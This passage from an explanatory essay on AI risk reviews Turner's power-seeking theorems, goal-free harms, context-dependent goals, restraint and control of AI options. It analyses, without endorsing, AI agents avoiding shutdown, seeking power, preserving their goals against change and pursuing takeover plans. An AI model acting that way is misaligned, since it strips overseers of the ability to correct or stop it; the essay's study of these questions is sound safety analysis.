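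POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s already, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in picks the better one, and its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

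The theorem about behaviour depends on counting the ways to assign utilities to outcomes. A simplified game of Pac-Man might have three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
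| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The player has to stay alive to reach either fruit, so survival is best in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future and can never leave the shutdown state. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. If the agent could remain in some other state instead of shutdown, at least as many of these rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour ending up there. With 100 other states to stay in, and no two rewards equal, shutdown would be best in one rearrangement out of 101.

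Real agents are rarely optimal, and they don't observe everything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes in some settings, such as a list of utilities, and gives a probability p(A) of ending in one set of outcomes and p(B) of ending in another. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B, n times over, if each arrangement of the settings that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, with no rearrangement counted twice. It follows that, within any family of rearrangements,

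(number with p(B) > p(A)) ≥ n × (number with p(A) > p(B)).

In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. An agent that minimised utility would satisfy the same inequality, since death has the lowest utility in only two of the six cases. The result also covers an agent that picks an ending at random. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to maximise utility, which is its main attraction for anyone who wants to do without that premise.

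A procedure is not retargetable if it always chooses death, whatever its settings, or if it lacks the skill to reach the alternatives. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores more widely can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more reward than the key in the first one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm is one that people can apply to many tasks.

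It also matters whether the rewards are for final outcomes or for single moves. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every first move except going down is fatal. If the rewards are for final outcomes, most ways of assigning them favour going down and surviving. If they are for the first move itself, four out of five favour a fatal move. A reward model that scores single answers is more like a reward for moves, so the theorem gives no reason to expect most such reward models to favour survival.

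Turner has since warned against overusing these theorems. One reason, given in a footnote to the 2022 paper, is that a reward function need not describe the goals of the agent it trains. The theorem counts settings of the training process, so to apply it to a trained agent, we have to assume that different rewards would give the agent different goals about outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call this step speculation.

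Another problem is that "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking at random, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. They also do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would take power from others. Avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man, for example, harms nobody. The theorems explain why shutdown is a poor way to achieve most goals about outcomes, but they don't establish whether a given AI has such a goal.

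### Harm without goals

Other dangers don't require the AI to want anything. Amber Dawn finds several of them convincing, although she is unsure about the case for extinction by default. Politicians could use AI to wage devastating wars, and executives could use it to pursue profit recklessly. If AI replaced most jobs within a few decades and governments managed the change badly, widespread poverty and unrest could follow.

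Errors can also become more serious when many people rely on the same system. Suppose that 1,000 power stations each use different control software, and that each program has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten stations will fail that day, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If the stations instead use copies of one model that all fail under the same conditions, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every station fails.

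People might also gradually hand over control of the economy to AI systems because those who refuse lose out to competitors. In the version Amber Dawn describes, humans realise too late that the AIs' goals conflict with their own. But competition between people is enough to cause the handover even if the AIs have no goals, and a society that couldn't run its food supply without systems it didn't understand would still be in a precarious position. Grace argues that employers lose money when they rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict, which is a reason to expect some resistance.

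Harm without goals is the easiest to find evidence for, because people already misuse technology and machines already fail. The scale of the harm is uncertain, however. Most misuse and accidents fall far short of catastrophe, so this argument needs a further premise about powerful weapons, shared failures or a dependence that people can't reverse.

### Present models and future agents

Defenders of the original argument reply that it was always about future general systems that can act on the world autonomously, as humans can, but more effectively. A hand-coded opponent in a shooting game is also an AI system, and nobody thinks its harmlessness refutes the argument. Laboratories are trying to build general agents, and they treat their models' shortcomings as problems to fix. On this view, a harmless model shows only that the laboratories haven't succeeded yet.

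This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that future agents will be safe because present models have no utility function. But it makes the argument hard to test. If good behaviour by present models is no evidence about future agents, bad behaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is difficult to treat as evidence either.

Even with this reply, defenders still have to show that general agents would be maximisers of the dangerous kind, which coherence theorems don't establish. Some defenders point out that people who care only about accumulating resources tend to gain power. Critics answer that humans, companies and countries change the world on a large scale without behaving like paperclip maximisers. Many people won't lie even when they are confident that a lie would help them and go undetected. People can also refuse to commit murder and still get rich, so firm limits on methods are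 compatible with considerable success.

A better defence is that a useful agent has to care about results at least some of the time. People want an agent when they know what result they want but not how to get it, and a system that cared only about its immediate actions would be little help. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but such AI could still have limits on its methods. Some defenders accept this and drop maximisation, arguing that an AI with open-ended goals and more competence than humans is dangerous enough without it. Their case then depends on what goals training produces.

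### Goals tied to context

One recent proposal drops the assumption that an agent's goals stay the same. It replaces the usual utility function u(s), where s is a state of the world, with u(s, c), which also depends on the context c, so the agent might want different things in different contexts.

Suppose developers reward two agents for reaching room D, and the best route goes through rooms A, B and C. One agent wants to reach D from the start and plans the route. The other wants to be in B when it is in A, in C when it is in B, and in D when it is in C. They behave identically in training, so they receive the same rewards. In an unfamiliar room, the planner may look for a way to D, while the other agent's behaviour depends on how its habits generalise.

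If advanced AI resembles the second agent, it might not stick to a plan to take over the world. Carrying out the plan would lead it into situations less and less like its training, where it might come to want something else. The usual argument that an AI will protect itself so that it can pursue its goals later assumes that it will still have those goals.

The proposal also relies on a counting argument. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways without ties. If an agent can rank them differently in each of four contexts, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations of rankings, and only six of these use the same ranking throughout. Hägele and colleagues similarly observe that systems which optimise one fixed loss are a vanishing fraction of all dynamical systems.

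Such counts are weak evidence about trained systems. A multiplier of exactly 3 is also just one of infinitely many possible multipliers, but gradient descent moved the one-parameter network towards it. Training on varied tasks might similarly favour a single goal that works everywhere. Contexts could also be defined so narrowly that u(s, c) fits any behaviour, as Shah's function for the twitching creature did.

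An agent may also try to prevent its goals from changing, as Omohundro's chess robot did. The proposal's author concedes that an AI might try to preserve the preferences it has in one context, but thinks it is unlikely to succeed across so many possible situations. Even if that is right, an AI can do a lot of harm before its goals change.

### What safety work should aim at

If AI systems pursue their training objectives, developers' priority is to specify better objectives and protect the reward signal. If systems pursue learned goals that nobody chose, a perfect objective is not enough, as the CoinRun experiments showed. Developers would also need to vary training situations, test systems in unfamiliar ones and find out what the systems have learned. If goals depend on context, developers would also need to test whether good behaviour in one context carries over to others. They might, however,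 be able to influence a system by changing its surroundings.

The power theorems suggest limiting what a system can do, or rewarding it for actions instead of distant outcomes. Amber Dawn points out that power is not useful for every goal, since an agent might have the goal of not having power. Such an agent would be hard to make useful. For example, an AI that got the highest reward for switching itself off would do so every time someone turned it on.

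*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* proposes "restrained" agents, which do not pursue scope-sensitive goals (roughly, goals for which a larger effect is always better), either as ends or as means. Its author fears any single set of values dominating the future, and thinks that alignment could make the concentration of power worse, because an AI that faithfully serves its owner would be very useful to an owner who wants to dominate others. Restraint would address both this danger and the danger from an AI's own goals.

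The obvious objection is that restrained systems won't be competitive. Bensinger expects that the first laboratories to build general AI will be rushing to do impressive things, which works against any system that limits its own impact or power. The essay on restraint raises the question of whether this disadvantage would be greater than the disadvantage of making systems aligned. Grace's observation that buyers dislike unpredictable side effects gives some hope that demand for restrained systems could offset the disadvantage, at least where the buyer bears the damage.

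The measures against misuse and accidents are more familiar. Amber Dawn favours heavy regulation, wider democratic control of AI, or both. Operators can avoid using the same model in every critical system, and keep people who can take over when a model fails.

Carlsmith describes the task as gaining enough control over both the motivations and the options of AI systems to use their labour safely. Controlling a system's motivations requires knowing what it wants, or whether it wants anything, which researchers can't yet determine reliably. Limiting its options depends less on this knowledge. A coding agent that cannot reach its scorer, other companies' servers or a bank account can do less harm whether it is seeking reward, pursuing a goal that nobody chose, obeying a criminal or making a mistake. But customers buy agents to work without help, so developers will face constant pressure to relax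 these limits.
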